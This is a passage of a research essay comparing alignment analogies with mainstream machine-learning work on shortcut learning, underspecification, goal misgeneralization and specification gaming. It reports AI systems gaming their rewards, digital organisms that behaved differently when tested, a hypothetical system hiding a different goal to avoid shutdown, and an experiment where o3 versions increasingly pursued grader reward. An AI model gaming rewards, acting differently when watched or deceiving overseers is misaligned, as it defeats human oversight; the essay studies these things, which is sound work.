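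Keeping later information out of the training text is also difficult, because some books are misdated and some old ones have modern introductions. Levine and colleagues filtered their text for anachronisms, but their model can still give some details about the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Before counting a 1936 result from such a model as a discovery, one would have to check that the training text didn't describe it.

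The independent researcher Michael Hla has tried something closer to Hassabis's test, using a model trained only on text from before 1900. Zhang (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese news article, that Hla gave the model a description of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the modern idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, even when Hla gave it the elevator thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to general relativity.

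We can learn little from these failures about whether physics was ready for the ideas, because the model may have been too weak. Zhang also reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues gave a model data from many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The data were suitable for finding the law, but the model produced a different wrong law for each system.

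Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that the weakness is general, and that language models have no mechanism for inventing new explanations when data are scarce. That now looks too strong as a claim about AI's creativity. In May 2026 AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Mullainathan called the result a genuine conceptual advance, although it drew on ideas already in the literature. But the models people have trained only on old text are small, so their successes are much stronger evidence than their failures.

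Telling a stronger modern model to forget what came later is unreliable. An experiment reported in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) suggests that the model would still draw on what it knows. Researchers gave a modern model pairs of competing scientific ideas, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's theory of the aether, and asked which one reinterpreted the existing theory. It chose correctly 87 percent of the time when it could see the names, but only 48 percent of the time when the researchers disguised them, no better than guessing. It still got relativity right every time, perhaps because it recognized the theory despite the disguise.

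Other experiments test models on work that appeared after their training data ended. *MOOSE-Star* (2026) used 200 papers from October 2025 and a model fine-tuned only on earlier data. The model had to search existing papers for the one that had supplied each new paper's key inspiration. It ranked the right paper among its top 25 candidates in 20 percent of cases, and among its top 100 in 29 percent. This method could help identify ideas that were a short step from the existing literature, but a miss could again mean only that the model was too weak.

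For the machine learning failures, the most useful models may be those in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*. Kelly, Malamud and colleagues trained a series with monthly cut-off dates from 2013 to 2024, when researchers reported many of these failures. One could ask each model many times how an image classifier with excellent test scores might go wrong in use, and see when good answers become common. If they were already common in the 2015 models, researchers could probably have found the idea well before anyone called it "shortcut learning."

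It would be even better to train two models with the same cut-off date, one with the alignment forums in its training text and one without. This comes close to removing only the analogy. If both models reached the idea equally often, the forums probably weren't needed for it.

An easier experiment could adapt *Reconstruction* (2026), which gives a model only the earlier works that a paper cites and checks whether the model can recover the paper's main idea. One could run this test on Langosco and colleagues' paper with and without the forum posts in its reference list. A bibliography is a strong hint, however, because someone who already had the idea chose the works in it.

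The same is true of any question that a present-day researcher puts to one of these models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that a test's design can leak the answer even when the training text is clean. Asking a 2015 model how a classifier with excellent scores might fail already reveals that excellent scores aren't enough, which may have been the hardest part to think of in 2015. Even if the model answers well nine times out of ten, that doesn't measure how likely human researchers were to find the answer in a given year, because they also need a reason to ask the question, and the time and money to run the experiment.

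## Shortcut learning, underspecification and the evolution analogy

By June 2019, when Hubinger and colleagues compared training with evolution, computer vision researchers had known for at least eight years that a program can learn the wrong patterns from its training pictures. In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros published *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, which Geirhos and colleagues call a comprehensive overview of the subject. A dataset is biased in this sense if its pictures differ systematically from those the program will be used on, for example because nearly all the cows stand on grass.

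| Date | Alignment | Mainstream machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | | Torralba and Efros on dataset bias |
| 2016 | Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss the evolution analogy online | |
| June 2019 | Hubinger and colleagues on learned goals | |
| April 2020 | | Geirhos and colleagues on shortcut learning |
| November 2020 | | D'Amour and colleagues on underspecification |
| May 2021 | First version of the experiments by Langosco and colleagues | |
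| October 2022 | Shah and colleagues add more examples | |

The 2019 paper appeared early enough to have influenced both 2020 papers, but only barely for the one on shortcut learning. Nicholas Rawlins confirmed the rat story to Felix Wichmann by email in November 2019, so Wichmann and his co-authors were already gathering material five months after the alignment paper appeared.

### Four kinds of rule

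Geirhos and colleagues explain shortcuts by narrowing down the rules that a network might use to tell stars from moons. Most possible rules are useless, such as calling a picture a star if it contains a white pixel, since both shapes are white. A smaller group of rules classifies the training pictures correctly. Some of these overfit, meaning that they depend on quirks of those particular pictures and fail on test pictures from the same source. A still smaller group passes that test too. It contains both the rule that the designers intended and the shortcuts, but only the intended rule keeps working when the pictures change systematically.

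In the star-and-moon experiment, a network could pass the ordinary test by using any of at least three cues: shape, position or the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. A simple network trained on 4,000 pictures learned to classify all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 51.0 percent when the shapes could appear anywhere.

They also trained a convolutional network on the same pictures, and it scored 100 percent both times. A convolutional network looks for the same patterns in every part of a picture, and this one then averaged the results over the whole picture, which discards most information about position. So the same biased data produced a shortcut in one network but not in the other.

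Geirhos and colleagues conclude that networks learn whichever solution is easiest for them. What is easy depends on the network's design, the training data, the measure of error and the procedure for reducing that error. Together these determine the network's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some rules more readily than others. This account is more detailed than the evolution analogy. The analogy illustrates that success in training doesn't settle what a system has learned, but it can't be used to predict that a convolutional network would do better on stars and moons.

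### Equally good models

D'Amour and colleagues studied what happens when the data leave several rules equally good. Let $R(f)$ be the average error of a model $f$ on data like its training data, and let $R_{\min}$ be the lowest error that the training procedure can reach. The models that nobody can tell apart by an ordinary test are roughly

$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{f : R(f) \le R_{\min} + \varepsilon\}$$

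for some small $\varepsilon$. If this set contains models that behave differently in use, the procedure returns one of them more or less arbitrarily.

Their simplest example is a textbook model of an epidemic. In a population of $N$, let $S$ people be susceptible and $I$ infected. If the disease spreads at rate $\beta$ and people stay infectious for $D$ days on average, then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S - \frac{I}{D}.$$

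Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so $S \approx N$ and infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. We can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately. For example, a growth rate of 0.2 per day fits $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ equally well. But with $D = 10$ the epidemic peaks when about 30 percent of people are infected at once, and with $D = 2$ it peaks at less than 5 percent. D'Amour and colleagues got forecasts whose peaks differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the value of $D$ at which the fitting program started. The early data were unbiased, but there were too few of them to determine which forecast was right.

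The researchers then looked for the same problem in real systems by retraining models and changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and other chance details of training. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier this way. The copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. When the pictures were heavily pixelated, average accuracy fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on pixelated ones.

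The researchers found the same thing in language models. They trained five copies of BERT from scratch, then trained each copy further on a task 20 separate times, producing 100 models. On one task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, every model got between 96.0 and 96.5 percent right. The researchers also tested sentences in which a stereotype about a profession might affect the answer, and measured how closely each model's reliance on gender followed the real share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the random seed affected the correlation about as much as changing the type of model.

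A high score didn't require the stereotype, since models with weak and strong correlations were about equally accurate. The researchers also had a model that predicted kidney injury from hospital records, partly by using the time of day. It scored just as well when they retrained it without the time stamp. If a good score doesn't require a shortcut, designers can sometimes train the shortcut away without lowering the score, which is a more hopeful conclusion than the evolution analogy suggests.

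D'Amour and colleagues credit three groups with already finding that language models' results on such tests vary with the seed used in the last stage of training. Those groups posted their papers between November 2019 and April 2020, and D'Amour's team extended the result to the earlier stage. The groups may have influenced one another, so their papers can't be counted as three independent discoveries. But three reports appeared in about six months, so it is hard to believe that the finding depended on an analogy with evolution.

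### What the mainstream papers cite

The shortcut-learning paper does not cite Hubinger's paper among its 143 references. Apart from Branwen's page on the tank story, its clearest link to alignment is a citation of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for the term "reward hacking", in a paragraph about reinforcement learning. Geirhos and colleagues could have deleted that citation without changing their argument.

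This missing citation is stronger evidence of independence than most because the researchers were unusually willing to credit informal sources. They cite a humorous blog, a recorded panel discussion, a paper from a joke conference and the private conversation about rats. They would probably have said so if they had taken the idea from Hubinger and colleagues. If we assume they would have cited the 2019 paper 70 percent of the time had it influenced them and 2 percent of the time had it not, the missing citation multiplies the odds of independence by 0.98/0.30, or a little more than three. For a missing citation to a typical forum post, the factor was less than 1.1.

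Earlier papers by Geirhos and his co-authors also suggest that they reached the subject of shortcut learning without any help from alignment. In 2018, Geirhos published a comparison of how humans and networks generalize. Another of his papers showed that image classifiers rely heavily on texture, so they classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen, a co-author, had studied networks that ignore almost everything a person would use to recognize an object. The 2020 paper connects these results.

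"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" draws analogies from psychology and education. Besides the rats and the students, it mentions Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from the people around it. It also adapts a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for interpreting animal behavior, and advises researchers not to credit a network with a sophisticated ability if a shortcut would explain its behavior. These analogies may well have helped the research, so one can doubt the evolution analogy without doubting analogies in general.

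The paper's closing pages include the claim that progress on shortcuts will bring "a better alignment between learned and intended solutions." This sentence is not evidence that the alignment literature influenced the paper, even though the wording is similar, because "alignment" is also an ordinary English word.

D'Amour and colleagues cite no alignment works. They cite few informal sources, so the omission is weaker evidence than it is in the shortcut paper. But they do cite many other predecessors, including statisticians' work on "Rashomon sets" (equally good models that explain the data differently) and other researchers' work on much the same thing under the name "predictive multiplicity". They also cite the shortcut-learning paper and agree with much of it. These sources in statistics and machine learning account for so much of the paper that very little is left to credit to the evolution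 analogy.

### The coin and the wall

The experiments that did come from alignment began with CoinRun, a video game that machine learning researchers had designed to measure how well agents generalize. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the right end. It earns 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 different levels, then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

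An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often, so Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible and counted how often an agent would hit it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later attempt to fix the problem, gives figures for a similar agent. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The 3.63-point difference may mean only that the agent was good at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall forever while the coin lay in view behind it. The fix, a method called ACE, raised the figure modestly, to 65.42 percent, but this nearly tripled the margin over the baseline.

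Langosco and colleagues next tested what the agent had learned to do instead. It might have learned to go right or to go to the wall at the end, and both would have produced the same behavior in training. So they built levels where the agent could pass through the wall, and it kept going right in all 114 cases. But the agent also had a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead, and its estimates were highest just before the wall. The two components had learned different proxies for the coin, so it is hard to say what "the goal" of the system was.

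Placing the coin at random in only 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much better at going for it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to fix the problem. Vision researchers would recognize this remedy, which is like adding a few photographs of cows on beaches to a classifier's training data.

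Another of Langosco's experiments closely resembles the thought experiment with red doors. The agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, following color rather than shape, as Hubinger and colleagues had imagined an agent might.

This is about as close as any of the experiments came to a specific prediction, but it shouldn't raise our trust in the evolution analogy much. There were only two options, so a guess would have been right half the time, and a correct prediction can at most double the odds that the analogy is reliable. Geirhos's earlier finding that networks rely on texture and largely ignore shape gave some reason to expect color over shape, but the analogy gave none.

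In the experiment taken from Barnett's forum post, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent kept collecting more keys than it could use. The comparison with evolution is more helpful here. Rich food was scarce for our ancestors, so they did well by eating it whenever they could find it. Now that it is plentiful, many people overeat.

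Langosco and colleagues use the evolution analogy in much this way to explain why stand-ins for a goal are so common. To explain which stand-in an agent will learn, they cite the shortcut-learning paper for features that are easier to learn and Singh's work for rewards that come more often. They also cite papers by Torralba and Efros and by D'Amour and colleagues. So most of the influence we can document runs from mainstream research to alignment.

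The 2022 paper by Shah and colleagues cites D'Amour's team but not Geirhos's, though Shah's team had probably heard of shortcut learning. Langosco and colleagues thank Shah for guidance on a paper that discusses it, and Shah's own paper includes the X-ray classifier that recognized hospitals, which Geirhos and colleagues had made one of their main examples. It is hard to believe that Shah's team worked independently of Geirhos's, so a missing reference does not prove independence.

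### A wrong goal or a bad rule?

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that goal misgeneralization is a type of failure under distribution shift. They add a distinction between losing competence and competently pursuing the wrong goal. Whether this is a new idea or a new name depends partly on whether researchers can tell the two cases apart.

They propose a test. Take the path $\tau$ that the agent follows in the new conditions. Let $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ be the probability of that path if something is pursuing one of many possible goals, and let $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ be its probability if a simple device is responding mechanically to whatever is in front of it. Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward is low and, on average,

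$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

This works well on a small grid. A path that went straight to the wrong square had a 0.9999 probability of coming from something with a goal, while a path that mostly wandered had a probability of 0.07. But the researchers wrote those paths themselves to imitate the two kinds of failure, and they acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes impossible in larger environments. They didn't apply it to CoinRun, where the evidence that the agent had a goal came from watching it and from experiments like the one with the wall.

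For image classifiers, the distinction between ability and goal more or less disappears. Langosco and colleagues say that the two are hard to separate there, whereas in reinforcement learning they correspond roughly to knowing how the environment works and knowing what earns reward. Shah and colleagues still apply the term "goal misgeneralization" to classifiers. In an appendix, they describe the X-ray classifier as having the goal "detect hospital" and a classifier of skin lesions as having the goal "detect rulers", because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often included a ruler. By that standard, any shortcut can be called a misgeneralized goal, so the term only renames it.

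One of their language examples is a borderline case. They showed the large language model Gopher ten sample dialogues about sums with exactly two unknown letters, in which it had to ask the user for the missing values. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked, "What's 6?" One can say that its goal was to ask at least one question or that it had learned a rule of asking before answering, and both descriptions predict the same behavior.

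The distinction matters more for agents that act over time, because a competent agent with a wrong goal can do worse than an incompetent one. The agent that followed a bad guide earned a large negative score, while Shah and colleagues note that acting randomly or doing nothing would usually have scored 0 or 1. We wouldn't expect this from the idea of shortcut learning. A classifier that relies on position does no better than guessing once position stops being informative, and in the star-and-moon experiment it also did no worse.

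The distinction also led to experiments that research on classifiers would not obviously have suggested. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples while being chased by monsters. Shields earned no reward but protected the agent, and a monster that hit a shielded agent was destroyed along with the shield. Agents trained only on 25-step games learned to value shields, because monsters were nearly always around. In 200-step games, they kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters and neglected the apples. The agents had changed their own conditions by destroying the monsters, whereas a classifier does not affect the images it is given.

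So "goal misgeneralization" only just passes the three tests for a new concept when applied to agents. It is narrower than shortcut learning, it makes at least one further prediction, and it led to new experiments. It mostly fails the tests when applied to image classifiers. In both cases, the remedy that worked best was one researchers already knew about, more varied training data.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects to the term for a different reason in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*. He imagines a system that seems, in training, to be trying to make people happy. It may have learned an idea of happiness that matches ours only until the system becomes powerful. Or it may have had a mixture of other drives that happened to produce kind behavior during training. "Misgeneralization" suits the first case, where a roughly correct goal has extended badly to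 new conditions, but it describes the second poorly, since there was no correct goal to extend.

The evolution analogy seems to be about the mixture of drives. Early humans wanted food, sex and affection, and in their surroundings this produced children. They did not start out trying to spread their genes and later misunderstand what that required. If Soares is right, the name "goal misgeneralization" hides the most distinctive part of the analogy and makes the problem sound more like an ordinary generalization failure than alignment writers intended. His objection is to the wording, though, and does not change the finding that the agent in CoinRun runs past the coin.

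### What only the evolution analogy predicted

Some of Hubinger and colleagues' claims have no counterpart in research on shortcuts. They distinguished between the objective an observer would infer from a system's behavior and the objective the system actually uses in an internal search. They noted that most organisms aren't trying to achieve anything. Plants, for example, do well by evolution's standard without pursuing any goal. Humans do have aims, and can do very badly by evolution's standard when they act on those aims in new ways.

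It is not clear that the agent in CoinRun resembles the human more than the plant. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, which consistently improved their performance. But when the decision to ask was based on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all.

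If so, the agent was more like the network that never learned what a star looks like than like a system that noticed the coin and preferred something else. People who use contraception, by contrast, usually know that sex can lead to reproduction. The CoinRun failure therefore supports the broad warning about training, but it is poor evidence for the narrower prediction that a system will understand what its designers want and competently pursue something else.

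The most worrying prediction is about deception. Shah and colleagues describe two hypothetical systems that behave identically in training. One does what its designers intended, and the other has a different goal but knows that people may shut it down if it misbehaves. Shortcut research doesn't cover this case, because a classifier that recognizes grass isn't hiding anything. Shah and colleagues argue for the possibility without an experiment, and they add that goal misgeneralization doesn't predict which of the two systems training will produce.

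*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026) examined whether models learn to pursue their reward. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded.

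The result supports the claim that training can give a model aims its designers did not want, but it is nearly the reverse of what happened to humans. If humans had developed like o3, each generation would have cared more than the last about spreading its genes. Someone relying only on the evolution analogy might have expected o3 to start caring about something that usually accompanies a good grade and to lose interest in the grader. The experiment also doesn't show whether the models run the kind of internal search that Hubinger and colleagues described, because it measured what they did when they held beliefs the researchers had given them.

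### Grading the contributions

The evolution analogy deserves no credit for the names "shortcut learning" and "underspecification", and hardly any for "goal misgeneralization". Shah proposed that last term, and Langosco's team adopted it in place of "objective robustness failure". All three names are ordinary generalization vocabulary. Names specific to the alignment discussion, such as "mesa-optimizer", didn't spread to the mainstream papers.

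The evolution analogy's predictions deserve moderate credit. The broad prediction, that a system can do well in training and still have learned the wrong thing, was correct but not original, because vision researchers had been documenting this since at least 2011. The prediction that an agent could stay competent while pursuing the wrong goal was more original. Langosco and colleagues think Hubinger's paper and a 2019 forum post by Vladimir Mikulik were perhaps the first to state this distinction explicitly, about two years before the experiments. The experiments confirmed that this can happen, but not that it is common. None of this work tested the predictions about internal search and deception.

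The grade for choice of problem depends on the research. Judging by their references and earlier papers, Geirhos and colleagues and D'Amour and colleagues would have done the same work if nobody had ever compared training with evolution. The goal misgeneralization papers clearly owe their subject to alignment. Both discuss catastrophic risk from AI, and Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco, who worked together on one of them, had independently proposed demonstrating the failure. That suggests the idea was common enough in alignment that no single person was essential. It is harder to say how much of this credit belongs to the evolution analogy in particular, because someone could have the same worry after thinking about mazes and doors.

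The alignment researchers' lead may also have been short. The agent that followed bad guides came from a team studying how agents learn from one another. The team had already noted this tendency in a March 2022 paper, ten months after the first version of Langosco's, and suggested training the agent with a wider range of partners. One team member, Ed Hughes, later pointed the example out to Shah's group. If the team noticed the problem without having heard of goal misgeneralization, the alignment researchers were less than a year ahead on the basic observation, though probably further ahead on the general concept. We don't know that the team noticed it independently, and several of the people involved worked at the same company.

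Alignment writers deserve substantial credit for the paper's methods, but the evolution analogy deserves almost none, because none of the methods required anyone to think about natural selection. Two of the experiments used designs from forum posts by Hubinger and Barnett. Lee Sharkey, a co-author of the paper, thought of the coin test and suggested using a set of games that mainstream researchers had built. The training algorithm was standard, and the test for whether an agent has a goal came from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind.

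## Specification gaming and the literal wish

The literal wish has a better record as a prediction than the evolution analogy. Norbert Wiener applied it to learning machines in 1960, more than twenty years before the earliest case in the best-known collection of programs that gamed their objectives. The alignment writers who later made the comparison popular have a weaker claim to having predicted such failures, because many of those cases were already in print when they wrote. One of these writers, Stuart Russell, had helped work out the mathematics of one common kind of failure in 1999.

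### Literal-minded magic

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) described checkers programs that adjusted their strategy by studying earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of training and play, the programs could beat the people who had written them. He concluded that a machine can do things its makers never thought of, and do them too fast for anyone to step in.

Wiener explained this danger with stories about magic. The sorcerer's apprentice makes a broom carry water, can't make it stop, and nearly drowns. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200. Soon afterward his son dies in factory machinery, and the company sends the family £200. Wiener expected machines to follow instructions just as literally. If a machine learned to fight by playing a war game, and the rules of the game didn't match what the country wanted, it might "win a nominal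 victory on points" while the country was destroyed.

Wiener worried about machines too fast to interrupt, but Eliezer Yudkowsky's genie is dangerous even when there is plenty of time to think. In a 2007 essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, he imagined someone asking a wish-granting device to get his mother out of a burning building. The device grants the wish with an explosion that hurls her out. Yudkowsky argued that a wish is safe only if it covers nearly everything the wisher cares about. In 2014, Russell used King Midas to make a similar point about the variables that an objective leaves out.

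### Early loopholes

Victoria Krakovna, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, has kept a public list called *Specification Gaming Examples* since 2018. A copy from 2021 or later contains 62 examples. The oldest two, from 1983 and 1984, concern Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat. In one, Eurisko gained points by falsely entering its own name as author of valuable items.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes Karl Sims's 1994 attempt to evolve virtual creatures that could walk. He built them from connected blocks and bred those with the highest average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for clever limbs or a snake-like crawl, but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some somersaulting to keep moving. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

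A fix can also open another loophole. Peter Krcah wanted creatures that jumped, so he measured how high their center of gravity rose. Some evolved into towers that scored well without moving. He then measured how high the block that had started lowest rose from the ground. Scores for some creatures improved almost tenfold, because they had evolved into long poles with heavy heads, which fell forward and swung their feet into the air.

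In another case, Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms and wanted to stop them from evolving faster reproduction. He tested every mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the inputs he used in the test, and stopped copying themselves whenever those inputs appeared. Alignment writers worry about systems that behave well only during tests, and a simple version of this had appeared by 2001 in programs with no understanding of testing.

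By 2013, even a hobby project could produce a good example of specification gaming. Tom Murphy's program PlayFun learned to play Nintendo games, and when it was about to lose at Tetris, it paused the game forever.

### Why circling can pay better than arriving

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. Since an untrained agent almost never reaches the goal by accident, they also rewarded it for moving toward the goal, a technique called reward shaping. They did not penalize it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

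A small example shows why. Suppose the bicycle starts three steps from the goal. It earns 10 points for arriving, which ends the ride, and 1 point for every step closer. Steps away cost nothing. Reinforcement learning programs usually value later rewards slightly less, so let each step of delay reduce a reward's value by 1 percent. Riding straight to the goal is then worth

$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2\,(1 + 10) \approx 12.8.$$

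If the bicycle instead goes one step forward and one step back forever, it earns a point on every other step:

$$1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 50.3.$$

Riding in a circle works the same way, because part of every lap brings the bicycle closer to the goal. The agent has found the best available plan, which is worth about four times as much as reaching the goal.

A short-sighted agent would do better by the designers' standard. If rewards lost 10 percent of their value per step, riding straight would be worth 10.8 and going back and forth only 5.3. Krakovna and colleagues similarly warn that a better learning algorithm may find a loophole that a worse one misses.

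Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a remedy in 1999. The designer gives every position $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and makes the bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ equal to

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount, here 0.99. In the bicycle example, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal. The first step forward, from distance 3 to distance 2, now earns $0.99 \times (-2) + 3 = 1.02$ points. The step back costs 0.97, since $0.99 \times (-3) + 2 = -0.97$.

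Over a ride of $T$ steps, each position in between enters the total twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus, so those terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The starting potential is −3. The bonuses add up to 3 if the bicycle reaches the goal, where the potential is 0, and also if it goes back and forth forever, because $\gamma^T$ shrinks to 0. Only the reward for arriving differs, so riding straight is worth 12.8 and going back and forth is worth 3. The bonuses still help the agent learn, since it can use them at every step to tell whether it is getting closer.

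Ng and his co-authors also proved that only bonuses of this form are safe in general, because any other bonus makes a wrong policy the best one in some environment. But the theorem helps only if the designer has already written down the goal correctly, so it would not have helped Sims, who had no correct measure of walking.

### The boat and the concrete problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) grouped such failures under "avoiding reward hacking", one of its five research problems. Its running example was an office-cleaning robot, which might close its eyes if rewarded for seeing no mess, or make new messes if rewarded for cleaning them up.

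Amodei and colleagues argue that these mistakes have causes in common, so the problem is more than individual designers writing poor objectives. They describe six such causes. For example, a robot usually can't observe its goal directly, so its reward has to depend on its sensor readings. A complicated system also has more places where a hack is possible, just as a long program has more bugs. General causes might have general remedies, and the paper sketches ten. One is to plant a deliberate weakness as a trip wire and stop the agent if it exploits that weakness.

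Six months later, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gave the example that people still use, an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race, but they score by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets over and over. According to the post's text in the AI Incident Database, the researchers had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games because they assumed a high score would reflect finishing the race.

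Krakovna and colleagues explain the boat as a case of bad shaping, like the bicycle. That isn't quite right, because the targets were the game's ordinary way of scoring, not a bonus OpenAI had added to a reward for winning. To apply the 1999 remedy, somebody would first have had to write a reward for finishing.

The boat's reward hack would probably have happened without any alignment writers, since nobody designed the experiment to produce one. But Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the post, had just co-written a paper on the subject and was ready to see a research problem in it. Others might have dropped the game from the benchmark or just recorded the high score. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, when researchers use games only to compare learning algorithms, it doesn't matter whether an agent wins by a loophole, and exploiting one may even be a good sign.

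### Who drew on whom

Amodei and colleagues cite 170 works. They took their examples of surprising solutions from evolutionary computing, including a circuit, reported by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in 2002, that was meant to oscillate regularly but evolved into a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. They also cite Bostrom, Yudkowsky and several theoretical papers on agents that seize control of their own reward. They do not cite Wiener, Sims, the bicycle example or the 1999 paper on shaping. Their discussion of reward hacking lists Goodhart's law as one of six causes but does not mention Midas or a genie.

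They present reward hacking as a generalization of "wireheading", in which an agent tampers with its reward signal, much as a person might wire up the pleasure center of their own brain. If they got the category from an analogy, it was probably this one rather than the literal wish.

Lehman and colleagues compare their programs to a genie who takes requests literally, but their paper has little to do with alignment. They trace the idea to a suggestion that Elizabeth Ostrowski made in a Michigan State University laboratory more than a decade earlier, and they chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions by researchers in their own field. They wanted to persuade biologists that digital evolution is creative. They mention alignment only in their discussion, as another field that might find the stories useful.

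Krakovna then took 14 of the 62 cases in her list from the paper by Lehman's group. She credited Gwern Branwen for ten more, including the bicycle, mostly for a collection of examples on his page about the tank legend. Krakovna and colleagues opened their 2020 article with the Midas story but took their technical explanation of the boat from reward shaping theory. They thanked two mainstream reinforcement learning researchers, Hado van Hasselt and Csaba Szepesvari, for feedback.

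Only eight of the 62 cases seem to come from work with an alignment motive: the boat, five agents that fooled a learned reward model or a human judge, a Road Runner player that killed itself at the end of one level to avoid losing in the next, and a text generator with an accidentally reversed reward. The other 54, or 87 percent, come from ordinary researchers, engineers and hobbyists. Deciding on motives takes some judgment, but reclassifying a few cases would hardly change the balance. The figures can't show how common specification gaming is, because people submit whatever amuses them.

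Twenty-six of the cases date from before 2016, or about one every 15 months from 1983 to 2015. Under the simple rate model, another case was therefore likely with or without an analogy.

### Did alignment supply the category?

A natural fallback is to credit alignment with the category of specification gaming, but not with the cases, which other people supplied. Without the category, a researcher whose simulated creature falls over and another whose simulated bicycle rides in circles would have no reason to read each other's papers.

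But the category already existed outside computer science. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". One of his examples was universities that hope for good teaching but reward professors for publishing. He partly blamed managers' fondness for simple, objective measures, and Lehman and colleagues explain Sims's creatures similarly. Kerr's idea covers the student who copies homework in the 2020 article, and with little change it also covers the boat.

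People working much closer to machine learning had also reached the general idea. In 1999, Marc Schoenauer and his co-authors published "Evolutionary algorithms as fitness function debuggers". They had tried to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of explosions, and their program produced high-scoring layouts that an expert thought absurd. Lehman and colleagues quote the first rule of biologists who breed proteins in the laboratory, "you get what you select for," which is almost the same as Russell's line about Midas.

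Alignment writers did not discover specification gaming, but they may have turned it into a research subject. Lehman and colleagues give good evidence that it had not been one in their own field. Researchers there treated surprises as obstacles, fixed the bugs and told the stories over drinks or in talks. Experienced researchers all knew about the problem, but it was nearly impossible to find in the literature, partly because reviewers expect a paper to report the experiment that finally worked. When William Punch's program found a low-energy form of carbon by putting every atom in the same place, the physicists he was working with corrected their model. The program then broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

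There were exceptions. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved a controller to stop aircraft on a carrier, and it learned to apply a force so large that the simulator recorded it as zero. His work on that loophole contributed to a new field, search-based software engineering, but the field studies how to test and improve software, not how to tell a learning system what one wants. The 1999 theory of shaping did concern objectives, but only the bonuses that designers add to them.

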